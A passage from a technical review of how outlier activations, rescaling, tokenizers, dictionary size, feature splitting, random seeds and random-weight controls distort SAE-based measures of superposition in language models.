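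The model depends on these entries, but they carry almost no information about the text. When Owen and colleagues set them to zero in Llama 2 7B, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 5.13 to about 8,977. Perplexity stayed at 5.13 when they replaced the entries with their average value. The entries thus work as constants, which attention layers use to absorb attention that isn't needed for other tokens. Not all models have them, and Owen and colleagues found none in OLMo 2 7B.

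Fixed thresholds like these miss the same pattern in small models, where the values are lower. McClendon and colleagues instead compared the largest entry with the median and found that the ratio increases with model size in Pythia, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Comparing superposition across model sizes therefore also means comparing models with different outliers. The outliers' coordinates depend on the random seed. Three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in seed had no coordinate in common among their three largest.

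Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of a layer's variance lies along the direction in which its activations vary most. In the middle layers of ten language models, the share was 70 to 99.9 percent. In Pythia-160M, it rose from 5 percent at the token embedding to 59 percent in layer 2 and about 93 percent in layers 3 to 6, then fell to 45 percent in layer 10. In untrained copies of the model, it was 4 to 5 percent at every depth. Any measure that is sensitive to outliers will therefore change between early, middle and late layers even if superposition doesn't.

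One outlier token per passage can greatly reduce *F*. Suppose ordinary tokens spread their activation evenly over 1,000 latents, so that *F* would be 1,000 without outliers. If the first token of each 128-token passage has 50 times the activation of an ordinary token, all in one additional latent, that latent has 28 percent of the total activation and *F* drops to about 258. If the SAE instead split the same outlier evenly over 64 additional latents, *F* would be about 834.

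SAEs do split outliers in this way. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs that keep the 64 largest latents on each token, and found that 38 to 106 latents in each model jointly reconstruct the dominant direction. Retraining the SAE from a different random start produced a different set. For the five most affected models, they looked at the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the model, and on average 43.5 to 48 of these had no match in another run.

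### Rescaling the activations

The simplest remedy is to divide all of a layer's activations by one constant before training the SAE. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) divides by the square root of the average squared norm, which makes the average squared norm 1 and results comparable across SAEs. Templeton and colleagues instead set the average squared norm to the number of dimensions *N*. Either choice removes *c* from the λ/*c* problem for two layers of the same width.

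The two conventions are not equivalent when layers have different widths. Activations scaled to *N* are √*N* times longer than activations scaled to 1, so at *N* = 2,304, the width of Gemma-2-2B, a λ of 5 in the first convention corresponds to about 0.1 in the second. Suppose *k* features at right angles are active on each token, with equal strengths. Each feature's strength is √(*N*/*k*) in the first convention and 1/√*k* in the second. The same λ then affects individual features equally in a wide and a narrow layer if *k* grows in proportion to *N* under the first convention, or if *k* stays the same under the second. Neither convention is neutral, because a comparison of widths is meant to find out, among other things, how the number of active features changes with width.

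The scaling constant is also easy to lose. Google trained its Gemma Scope SAEs on activations scaled to an average squared norm of 1, but *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the developers folded the constant into the released weights. This makes the SAEs simpler to run, but users don't have the number they need to compare the listed penalty with another SAE's.

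Outliers also inflate the constant. In the example with a first token 50 times as long as the others, the average squared norm of a 128-token passage is (2,500 + 127)/128, or about 20.5. Dividing by its square root shrinks ordinary tokens to 0.22 of their length, and the effective penalty on them is 4.5 times what it would be without the outlier.

Rescaling each token separately avoids this. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains one SAE on activations from many layers, subtracts the mean of each activation's entries and divides by their standard deviation. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares two models using identical SAE settings and rescales every activation to length √*N*. Both methods give layers, models and tokens the same scale, but they discard any information the model carries in a token's norm. The effect of rescaling also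 differs between models. In Delisle and Tan's tests, the standardization used in *ScopeSAE* left the error outside the dominant direction almost unchanged in GPT-2, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it raised the unexplained share of variance outside that direction from 32 to 47 percent.

### Fixing the number of active latents

Another way to avoid the λ/*c* problem is to drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents on each token. Multiplying a layer's activations by *c* then multiplies every latent by *c* and leaves the shares, and so *F*, unchanged. Lawson and colleagues, who trained one SAE on all the layers of a model, used this rule and measured error as a fraction of the variance. Plain squared error would have given more weight to the layers with the largest norms.

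But using the same *k* for every layer assumes that a typical token activates about as many features in each. If it activates 20 features in one layer and 100 in another, an SAE with *k* = 64 has spare latents in the first, which it can use to split features, and too few in the second. The best choice of *k* is an open question. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team released SAEs with both *k* = 50 and *k* = 100 for the same layers of the same models.

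With a fixed *k*, outliers can also leave few active latents for ordinary features. On tokens with massive activations, Delisle and Tan's SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on the dominant direction. Naihin and Stambler found a related problem in a layer of Qwen3-8B, using a common SAE variant that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens. A latent's activation grows with both the token's norm and how well the directions match, so on tokens with large norms, latents that match poorly are still selected. On the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, the reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the activations. The usual check, total variance explained, did not reveal the problem, because it was 77 percent both for this SAE and for one without the fault.

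Their alternative multiplies the match in direction by the norm raised to a learned power, which training set to about 0.26. A power of 1 would give an ordinary SAE, and a power of 0 would ignore the norm. Average accuracy at classifying text with single latents rose from 67 to 81 percent across eight tasks. The ordinary SAE did better only on sentiment, by 3.5 points, which suggests that the norm carries some information about sentiment.

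### Leaving outliers out

Researchers can also exclude outlier tokens, but the rule for excluding them has to fit the model. Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance along the dominant direction in passages of up to 128 tokens, with and without the first token and any special tokens, such as a marker for the start of a text:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token | Without first and special tokens |
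|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token removes the outliers in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B but has almost no effect on them in Qwen-2.5-7B. A comparison that applies this rule to all three models would still set layers without outliers against layers with them.

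*Qwen-Scope* filters by size instead, removing activations with extremely large norms, but does not give the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on Qwen3-8B. In layer 7, every cutoff removed 0.8 percent of the activations and reduced the dominant direction's share of variance from 99.7 to 2.9 percent. In layer 30, the cutoff of 20 removed nothing and the share stayed at 75 percent, while the lower cutoffs reduced it to 8 percent. An SAE trained on filtered activations also poorly reconstructs the tokens that were filtered out. For GPT-2, its squared error over all tokens was 3.5 times the total variance.

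To correct for this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction from the activations, train the SAE on the rest, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred in another run from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Across the whole dictionary, the share that recurred stayed between 44 and 68 percent, so outliers explain only part of the difference between SAEs from different runs.

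Since no remedy works for every model, it is safest to report a measure under several. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) does this for a measure of effective depth in sixteen models, repeating it after excluding the start token, after normalizing each token, and after removing the dominant direction. The values changed substantially, most of all in Gemma-3-12B. Every model still fell below a reference value under all three controls, except Pythia-70M when only the start token was excluded. None of these studies did the same for ψ, so we don't know how much outliers have affected its published values.

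### Rescaling single neurons

The weight signature, the product of a neuron's input weight norm and its bias, has a scale problem of its own. A ReLU neuron with input weights *w*, bias *b* and output weights *v* adds *v* ReLU(*w*·*x* + *b*) to the network. Because ReLU(*cy*) = *c* ReLU(*y*) for any positive *c*,

$$\frac{v}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w \cdot x + c\,b) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$$

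Multiplying the input weights and bias by *c* and dividing the output weights by *c* leaves the network's output unchanged but multiplies the signature by *c*². With *c* = 10, the toy model's signature for five features in two dimensions goes from −0.54 to −54, much more negative than its value for ten features.

Many language models use smooth functions for which this identity holds only approximately, but the gains that follow normalization create a second ambiguity that affects any nonlinear function. Doubling the gains before an MLP layer and halving its input weights leaves the computation unchanged but halves the signature. Srivastava and Kanan found that these gains grow with depth across 16 language models from nine families, most clearly before the MLP layers. One should therefore multiply the gains into the weights before comparing signatures between layers. Dividing the bias by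 the weight norm, instead of multiplying the two, would remove the factor of *c*². In the toy model, this ratio still falls as features crowd together, from −0.37 for five features to −1.85 for ten and −22.5 for a hundred.

Rescaling a neuron can change whether a layer counts as being in superposition. Two features with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. Multiplying the first neuron's activation by ten changes the directions to (10, 1) and (10, −1), which almost coincide. A linear decoder still recovers both features exactly, so the packing degree rises from 0 to 1, though the network computes the same function. MLP activations in a ReLU network can be rescaled in this way, but residual-stream activations cannot.

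| Measure | Every activation *c* times larger | One ReLU neuron *c* times larger, its output weights *c* times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probes | No change, if the probe has no weight penalty | Same F1 for that neuron alone, but ranking by average difference favors it |
| Weight signature | Divided by *c*, if smaller input weights compensate for larger inputs | Multiplied by *c*² |
| SAE entropy (ψ) | Equivalent to λ/*c* at fixed λ; no change at fixed *k* | Can change, even after normalization of the whole layer |
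| Output head overlap | No change, since every row has length 1 | Does not apply |
| Explained neurons | No change | No change |
| Packing degree | No change, if the tolerance is a fraction of the variance | Can change |

### Different tokenizers, different inputs

Normalization cannot correct for differences in how models split text into tokens. Delisle and Tan ran the same Wikipedia passages through several models, truncating each passage at 512 tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer produced 12,831 tokens, Pythia's 13,103, Llama-3.1-8B's 13,597, Gemma-2-2B's 13,810 and Qwen-2.5-7B's 14,160, 10 percent more than GPT-2's. The Llama and Gemma totals include 128 start markers that those tokenizers add by default.

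Whether a layer has an outlier problem can depend on whether a script adds just one marker token to each passage. In Gemma-2-2B, the dominant direction accounted for 77 percent of the variance with the marker and 9 percent without it.

How a tokenizer splits words also affects *F* directly, because *F* sums latent activation over tokens. Suppose one tokenizer has a single token for "photosynthesis" and another splits it into three. If a plant biology latent is equally active on every token, the word adds three times as much to its total activation in the second model. The same happens across any language or type of text that one tokenizer splits more finely.

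If one model's tokenizer splits a word into three pieces and another's keeps it whole, the first model must combine the pieces to represent the word, while the second can look it up in its token embedding. The first model tends to do this in its early layers. A probe for multi-token words would find a feature in its MLP layers that the second model doesn't need to compute there, although both models represent the word.

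When researchers treat tokens as features, the vocabulary size sets the feature count. If two models have 1,000 dimensions each, but one has 50,000 tokens and the other 150,000, the first has 50 tokens per dimension and the second 150, so the second seems to have three times as much superposition. The average squared overlap between token directions, which Liu and colleagues used as their measure, hardly differs, since its minimum is 0.00098 for the first vocabulary and 0.00099 for the second. But each direction in the second model overlaps with three times as many others, so the minimum total of one token's squared overlaps with all the rest is 149, compared with 49 in the first. Even this threefold difference may mean little, because the extra 100,000 tokens may be words that the first model also represents, but as several tokens each.

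The effect of vocabulary size on SAEs depends on how closely their latents follow individual tokens. If many latents respond to one token each, a larger vocabulary would raise *F* without the model having learned anything more. Ait Hou and Hwa's evidence suggests that neurons follow tokens closely, at least in GPT-2's early layers, where a shared word produced much more overlap than a shared meaning. We therefore expect vocabulary size to most affect comparisons of early layers.

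Comparing models that share a tokenizer removes tokenizer differences. Delisle and Tan got the same token counts for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, so differences between those two models cannot come from tokenization. For models from different families, they fixed the articles and let the number of tokens vary. Every model then receives the same text, but the models produce different numbers of activations at different points in it. Measuring only where both tokenizers end a token would align the positions, although the text before them would still be split differently.

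### Which text, and how much

Even with one model, one SAE and one tokenizer, the length of the sampled passages changes the reading. Delisle and Tan tested a public SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M on passages of three lengths:

| Passage length | Variance along the dominant direction | Total variance unexplained | Variance outside that direction unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
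| 512 tokens | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 tokens | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The SAE is five times worse on long passages when judged by the total, but slightly better outside the dominant direction, because each passage has only one first token and longer passages dilute that outlier. *F* would shift for the same reason. In the earlier example with 1,000 ordinary latents and a first token 50 times as active as the others, *F* is about 258 for 128-token passages and about 949 for 2,048-token passages.

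The subject of the text also matters, since a latent for Python code has no share in a sample of novels. Bereska and colleagues recommend sampling text that reflects the network's training data. That is sound advice for one network, but when two networks had different training data, a common text is unfamiliar to at least one of them. If each network gets its own text instead, a difference in ψ may come from the texts.

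By comparison, sample size seems to be a small problem for *F*. In an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues found that *F* levels off after about 20,000 samples. This can happen well before every latent has appeared. A latent active on one token in 100,000 has only an 18 percent chance of appearing in 20,000 independent tokens, but its share of the total activation is normally so small that missing it hardly changes the entropy. In the same layer, about 21,000 latents were active at least once, while *F* was 5,600. A count of active latents would keep rising for much longer.

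The figure of 20,000 tokens may not carry over to other models, because larger ones learn rarer features that need more text to appear. Tokens from the same passage are also far from independent. A sample of 20,000 tokens in passages of 128 comes from only about 156 passages, perhaps too few to cover the subjects that a large model knows. Repeating the measurement on a fresh sample of passages would show how much of a difference in ψ between two layers comes from sampling.

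## How dictionary settings change the reading

Measuring *F* on a fresh sample of text shows how much it depends on the text, but *F* also depends on the SAE, which the researcher designs. Dictionary size sets an upper limit on *F*, and below that limit *F* can grow with the dictionary while the network stays the same. The sparsity setting, the type of SAE, the random seed and the amount of training data all change which latents the SAE learns.

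### The cap on ψ

Since *F* cannot exceed the number of latents, *D*, ψ cannot exceed the expansion factor, *D*/*N*. With 4 latents per dimension, ψ can be at most 4 effective features per dimension, however many the layer has; with 64, it can reach 64.

Bereska and colleagues used dictionaries of different relative sizes in one paper. For image classifiers, they trained SAEs with 4 latents per dimension. For Pythia-70M, they used SAEs trained by other researchers, with 32,768 latents for 512-dimensional activations, or 64 per dimension. For the models that reverse and sort sequences, they used 100 latents at every width, so the cap on ψ rose from 2.2 at 45 dimensions to 10 at 10 dimensions. A ψ of 3 would be close to the cap in the image classifiers but less than a twentieth of it in Pythia. They found 5,600 effective features in one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, which gives a ψ of 10.9, above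 the cap of a 4× dictionary.

Dead latents, which never activate on a large sample of text, lower the cap further. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on ten million tokens. Their dictionaries for the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which 2, 35 and 65 percent were dead, leaving about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live. The largest dictionary thus had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only 11 times as many that could contribute to *F*. Two SAEs with the same expansion factor can therefore have quite different caps. Reports of ψ should include the share of dead latents and the cutoff that defines them.

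### How splitting raises *F*

A larger dictionary often replaces one latent in a smaller dictionary with several narrower latents, which is known as feature splitting. For example, a latent for text in capital letters might split into one for abbreviations and one for shouting. Suppose an SAE has two latents with shares of ½ each, so *F* = 2. If one of them splits into two equal halves, the shares become ½, ¼ and ¼, and *F* rises to 2.83 even though the network has not changed.

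If a latent with share *p* splits into *m* equal parts, the entropy rises by *p* ln *m*, so

$$F_{\text{after}} = m^{p}\, F_{\text{before}}$$

In the example, *m* = 2 and *p* = ½, which raises *F* by 41 percent. If latents with a fifth of the total activation each split into ten, *F* rises by 58 percent. If every latent splits in two, *F* doubles.

Whether this is an error depends on how the network uses the distinction. If later layers treat abbreviations and shouting differently, the larger dictionary may be more accurate. Bereska and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a wider SAE discovers features or creates them. They looked for spurious splits by searching for latents that always activate together, but concluded that their method, an eigenvalue decomposition, could not detect more than *N* features. This test would also miss latents that split by context, since abbreviations and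 shouting rarely occur on the same token.

Feature absorption is a related fault. An SAE may have a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion", and the general latent may not activate on "lion". This lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the two features have strength 1 and directions at right angles. Activating both latents on "lion" takes 2 units of activation, whereas one latent pointing halfway between the two directions needs only 1.41. If 10 of 100 words that start with L are "lion", absorption raises *F* for this pair of latents from 1.36 to 1.49. If 60 of them are "lion", it lowers *F* from 1.94 to 1.87. Absorption can therefore bias *F* in either direction. More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one ReLU SAE for Gemma-2-2B with 16,384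 latents, mean absorption was 4.1 percent after 5 million training tokens, 2.1 percent after 50 million and 5.3 percent after 500 million.

### Does the count level off?

Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets shorter. To find out whether *F* behaves the same way, they trained small networks on a task with a known structure. Each input has 12 random bits in three groups of four, plus three entries that mark one group as active. The network must output whether the number of ones in the active group is odd or even. Each network has a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, so there is a limit to how many meaningful features it could need.

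They trained SAEs on the hidden layer with 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 latents per neuron, or 32 to 1,024 in all, and set the penalty coefficient λ to 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. For each combination they used five random seeds and three SAEs per seed. With λ at 0.1 or more, *F* leveled off as the dictionary grew. With λ at 0.01, it kept growing over the whole range, which they attribute to feature splitting. With λ at 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

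The plateau is good evidence that dictionary size need not determine *F*. It does not show that the value of *F* at the plateau is correct, because λ also affects *F*. The useful range of λ depends on the scale of the activations, so 0.1 can't be assumed to suit another network. A network with 64 neurons and 15 inputs also has far less to represent than a language model.

There is a specific reason to doubt that *F* would level off in a language model. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) treats SAE training as a problem of allocating latents. If feature *i* occurs with frequency *pᵢ* and the SAE gives it *nᵢ* latents, the remaining loss on that feature is some function *Lᵢ*(*nᵢ*), and training minimizes

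$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = D$$

Extra latents don't help with a feature that has a single direction, since one is enough, but they keep helping with a feature whose values lie on a curve or surface.

Suppose a network represents the time of year as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE activates only the latent with the nearest direction. With 4 latents spaced evenly around the circle, the average squared error is 0.18. It falls to 0.050 with 8 latents and 0.013 with 16, but never reaches zero. Since the SAE uses the latents equally, *F* equals their number, and 16 of them give a ψ of 8 for a single feature in two dimensions. Going from 8 latents to 16 removes 0.037 of error, or 0.0046 per added latent. A latent for a new one-directional feature of the same strength would remove an error of 1 each time that feature occurs. Adding latents to the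 circle therefore lowers the loss more than adding one for the new feature when the circular feature is over about 216 times as frequent. Features in text differ in frequency by much more than that, so a larger dictionary may keep splitting common features while missing rare ones.

A larger λ would encourage this splitting, the opposite of its effect in the parity experiment. Four latents could rebuild any point on the circle exactly with two active at once, but their activations would add up to as much as 1.41, against about 1 for a single latent pointing the right way. The allocation model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular parts of the space. The paper concedes that real SAEs violate both assumptions, so the argument above is a reason to check for a plateau, not a prediction that none exists.

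### What counts as identical settings

Bereska and colleagues trust comparisons made under identical settings. These comparisons are valid only if changing the settings affects both networks in the same way, which may not happen. Suppose layer A has two equally used features that split easily, and layer B has three equally used features that do not. In a small dictionary, *F* is 2 for A and 3 for B. In a larger one, each of A's features splits into two latents, so *F* rises to 4 for A but stays at 3 for B, and the order reverses even though both layers have the same settings each time.

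When the layers have different widths, it isn't clear which settings count as identical. For example, if two layers have 512 and 2,048 dimensions and each represents 10,000 equally used features, the correct values of ψ are 19.5 and 4.9. The table gives the values an SAE would yield if it found as many of these features as its dictionary could hold, and the values if splitting filled every latent.

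| Dictionary | ψ at 512 dimensions | ψ at 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 latents per dimension, no splitting | 8.0 | 4.9 |
| 8 latents per dimension, splitting fills the dictionary | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 16,384 latents for both, no splitting | 19.5 | 4.9 |
| 16,384 latents for both, splitting fills the dictionary | 32.0 | 8.0 |

With the same expansion factor, the cap hides most of the difference between the layers, and complete splitting hides all of it. With the same *D*, complete splitting makes ψ inversely proportional to width, whatever the layers represent. Constant ψ across widths at a fixed expansion factor, or ψ falling as 1/*N* at a fixed *D*, may therefore reflect only the dictionaries. Training dictionaries of several sizes at each width would show whether *F* depends on *D*.

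Using the same λ is no better, because its effect depends on activation scale and on the training run. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, a ReLU SAE with λ = 0.012 activated an average of 1,400 latents per token after training on 5 million tokens and 1,290 after 500 million, with the same dictionary and layer.

SAEs with the same reconstruction error can still give different values of *F*, because a researcher can reach a given error with either a larger dictionary or more active latents. Such SAEs can also find different proportions of the features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents, all explained about 71 percent of the variance. One of them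 recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

The claim of Bereska and colleagues is reasonable for layers of the same width and similar activation scale, if the layers rank in the same order when the dictionary size changes. A single choice of settings is not enough to support a comparison across widths.

### Which *N*?

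For the residual stream and the attention output, *N* is the model dimension *m*. For an MLP layer, *N* could be either the number of neurons or the length of the output, which are 2,048 and 512 in Pythia-70M.

Bereska and colleagues measured the MLP output and divided by 512, though they call the result a ratio to neurons. They give two figures for *F* in the same MLP layer. One is a peak of 10,000 effective features, which they describe as 20 times the number of neurons, and the other is the 5,600 already mentioned. Dividing these by 512 gives ψ = 19.5 and 10.9, while dividing by the 2,048 neurons gives 4.9 and 2.7. The choice of *N* changes ψ by a factor of four, and the difference between the two figures for *F* changes it by a factor of almost two.

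Replacing 512 with 2,048 doesn't properly correct this either, because the output has fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Suppose that each of the 2,048 neurons represents one feature and all are used equally. The neurons are not in superposition, so an SAE trained on them should give ψ = 1. The output weights then send the 2,048 features into 512 dimensions, so an SAE trained on the output should give ψ = 4. Both values are correct, but the first describes how the layer computes features and the second describes how it passes them on. An MLP output will therefore tend to have a higher ψ than an attention output of the same width, which alone could make MLP layers look more superposed.

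Activations may also fill only part of their space. If they vary mainly within 200 of 512 dimensions, dividing by 512 understates how crowded the features are. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this kind of collapse in attention outputs.

### The number of active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tests what happens when SAEs that fix the number of active latents use the wrong number. In a toy model with 50 correlated features, about 11 of which are active at a time, an SAE with 11 active latents learned the true features exactly. With 5 active latents, it merged features that tend to occur together, which affected every latent. With 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct.

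Nobody knows the right number for a layer of a language model. In this toy model, setting it too low does more harm than setting it too high, so it seems safer to err on the high side and repeat the measurement at two or three values.

### Seeds and SAE types

Delisle and Tan's SAEs differed from run to run, and other studies have measured how much of a dictionary depends on random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, once using the weights that detect each latent and once using the direction that reconstructs it. A pair counted as shared if both methods produced it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure,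 42 percent of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were shared. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of latents appeared in just one.

The overlap fell with more latents or more active latents, and rose with longer training. It differed between models even at the same expansion factor and was much lower for Llama 3 8B. This is further evidence that using the same expansion factor for two networks does not make their dictionaries equally reliable.

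Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs that differed only in seed and checked how often each latent reappeared. They called a latent stable if at least 95 percent of the other runs had a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5 percent did. They also compared SAE types, all with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
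|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activation | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK (keeps the *k* largest latents) | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The ReLU SAEs are far more stable but reconstruct the activations less well. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training tokens from 10 million to 10 billion, the share of unstable latents in the main TopK setup fell and then levelled off at around 8 percent.

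Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They report a consistency of 0.80 between TopK SAEs trained on language-model activations. They measure consistency as the average cosine similarity of matched latents rather than the share of latents above 0.7, so a dictionary could score 0.80 with many poor matches. They also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, the reverse of the other two studies' finding, but they tested this on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and set *k* to the true number of active features.

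They support their view with a theorem. If two dictionaries reconstruct the same data exactly with *k* active latents, and each satisfies a uniqueness condition, they must agree apart from the order and scale of their latents. The theorem requires the data to include a particular set of inputs, whose size is *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* latents from the dictionary. For 16 latents and *k* = 3, that is 940,800 inputs. For 16,384 latents and *k* = 64, the number of inputs has more than 360 digits. This requirement is sufficient and may not be necessary, but the theorem offers no guarantee for dictionaries of a practical size.

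None of these studies computed *F*, and unstable latents may affect it less than one would expect. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, unstable latents were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, and stable ones on 0.44 percent. At those rates, only about 3 of the 64 latents active on a token are unstable. The unstable latents also occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in the same plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 nearly every time but divided the plane differently in each run. Two such runs could have entirely different latents in the plane and still give almost the same *F*.

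*F* can also be right when the latents are wrong. When Korznikov and colleagues made their 3,200 artificial features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, while another type of dictionary, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 features. If BatchTopK used its 3,200 latents about equally, *F* would still be close to 3,200 and ψ close to the correct value of 32.

Seed effects could nevertheless bias a comparison between layers. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds in the early layers and the last layer than in the middle ones, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that instability generally decreased with depth in GPT-2 and Gemma-2 but not always in Pythia. An SAE-based measure therefore tends to be least reliable in early layers. In their small experiments, Bereska and colleagues trained three to five SAEs for each setting and reported the spread. Doing this for language models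 takes more compute, but it is the only direct way to measure how much of a difference in ψ comes from the seed.

### Training data for the SAE

An SAE's reconstruction can become accurate long before its latents stabilize. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. A BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B shared 2 percent of its latents with the reference at 5 million tokens, 17 percent at 25 million and 29 percent at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the figures were 28, 41 and 47 percent. Reconstruction was already close to the reference's at 5 million tokens.

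Selecting training activations that were far apart, instead of at random, raised their average norm by 19 to 29 percent in Gemma-2-2B and worsened reconstruction. Researchers who compare ψ between two networks should therefore match the number of SAE training tokens and how they were sampled, and should not treat a good reconstruction score as proof that the SAE has trained long enough.

### Networks with random weights

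A network with random weights is a natural control. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active latents on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They tested how well a language model could describe the latents. In the larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random copies as for trained ones. In a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance.

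The reason may lie in the text. Any given word is absent from most positions, so words are sparse, and Heap and colleagues show that multiplying superposed inputs by a random matrix leaves them superposed. An SAE on a random network may simply recover which token is present. If it has one latent per token and all tokens activate their latents equally strongly, *F* is the exponential of the entropy of the token frequencies, which depends only on the text. If that entropy were 7 nats, *F* would be about 1,100 and ψ in a 512-dimensional layer would be 2.1, even though the network had learned no features.

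Some measures separate trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues counted how many different tokens activate each latent. This diversity grew with depth in the trained models, but in the random copies it was usually lower and did not grow. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable latents collapsed when they trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, although language models still gave the latents good descriptions.

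Measuring ψ in a copy of the model with random weights, using the same SAE settings, would show how much of a reading comes from the text and the architecture. The copy's activations need to be similar in scale to the trained model's, or the same λ will act differently. Random weights drawn with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix seem better for this than the model's actual starting weights. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, they brought total latent activation in the larger models closer to that of the trained model.

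### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, keeping parts of some of them at or near their random starting values. One version fixed the reconstruction directions, and another fixed the weights that detect each latent. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each reconstruction direction move only while its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at 0.8 or above.

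The soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.87 on the quality of latent descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. On detecting concepts with a single latent, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72 respectively, and on editing facts in the model's output they were 0.73 and 0.72. In one comparison, the soft-frozen SAEs explained 79 percent of the variance and the fully trained ones explained 85 percent.

These directions are less random than a cosine of 0.8 suggests. A direction of length 1 with a component of 0.8 along its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to a given random direction. A soft-frozen latent can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 or a little more with a real feature, just short of 0.7, the seed studies' threshold for treating two latents as the same. The fully fixed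 versions are a stricter control, and they did worse, explaining 58 to 60 percent of the variance. With fixed reconstruction directions, the score for editing facts was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training. However, fixed random directions matched full training at detecting concepts with a single latent in one setting, with a score of 0.70.

For ψ, the useful experiment would be to compute *F* with fixed random directions in both networks being compared. If the networks still differed, the difference would reflect how their activations are distributed and would not be evidence about learned features. Korznikov and colleagues did not measure *F*, so we do not know which published differences in ψ would pass this test.

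### Dictionaries trained on several layers or models

Training a separate SAE for each layer leaves two lists of latents with no agreed correspondence. A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoids this by learning one dictionary for several layers, or for several models that read the same text. Each latent has a single activation *zᵢ* on a token and a separate direction *dᵢˡ* for each layer or model *l*. In its basic form, the loss is

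$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l} \lVert x_l - x'_l \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} z_i \sum_{l} \lVert d_i^{\,l} \rVert$$

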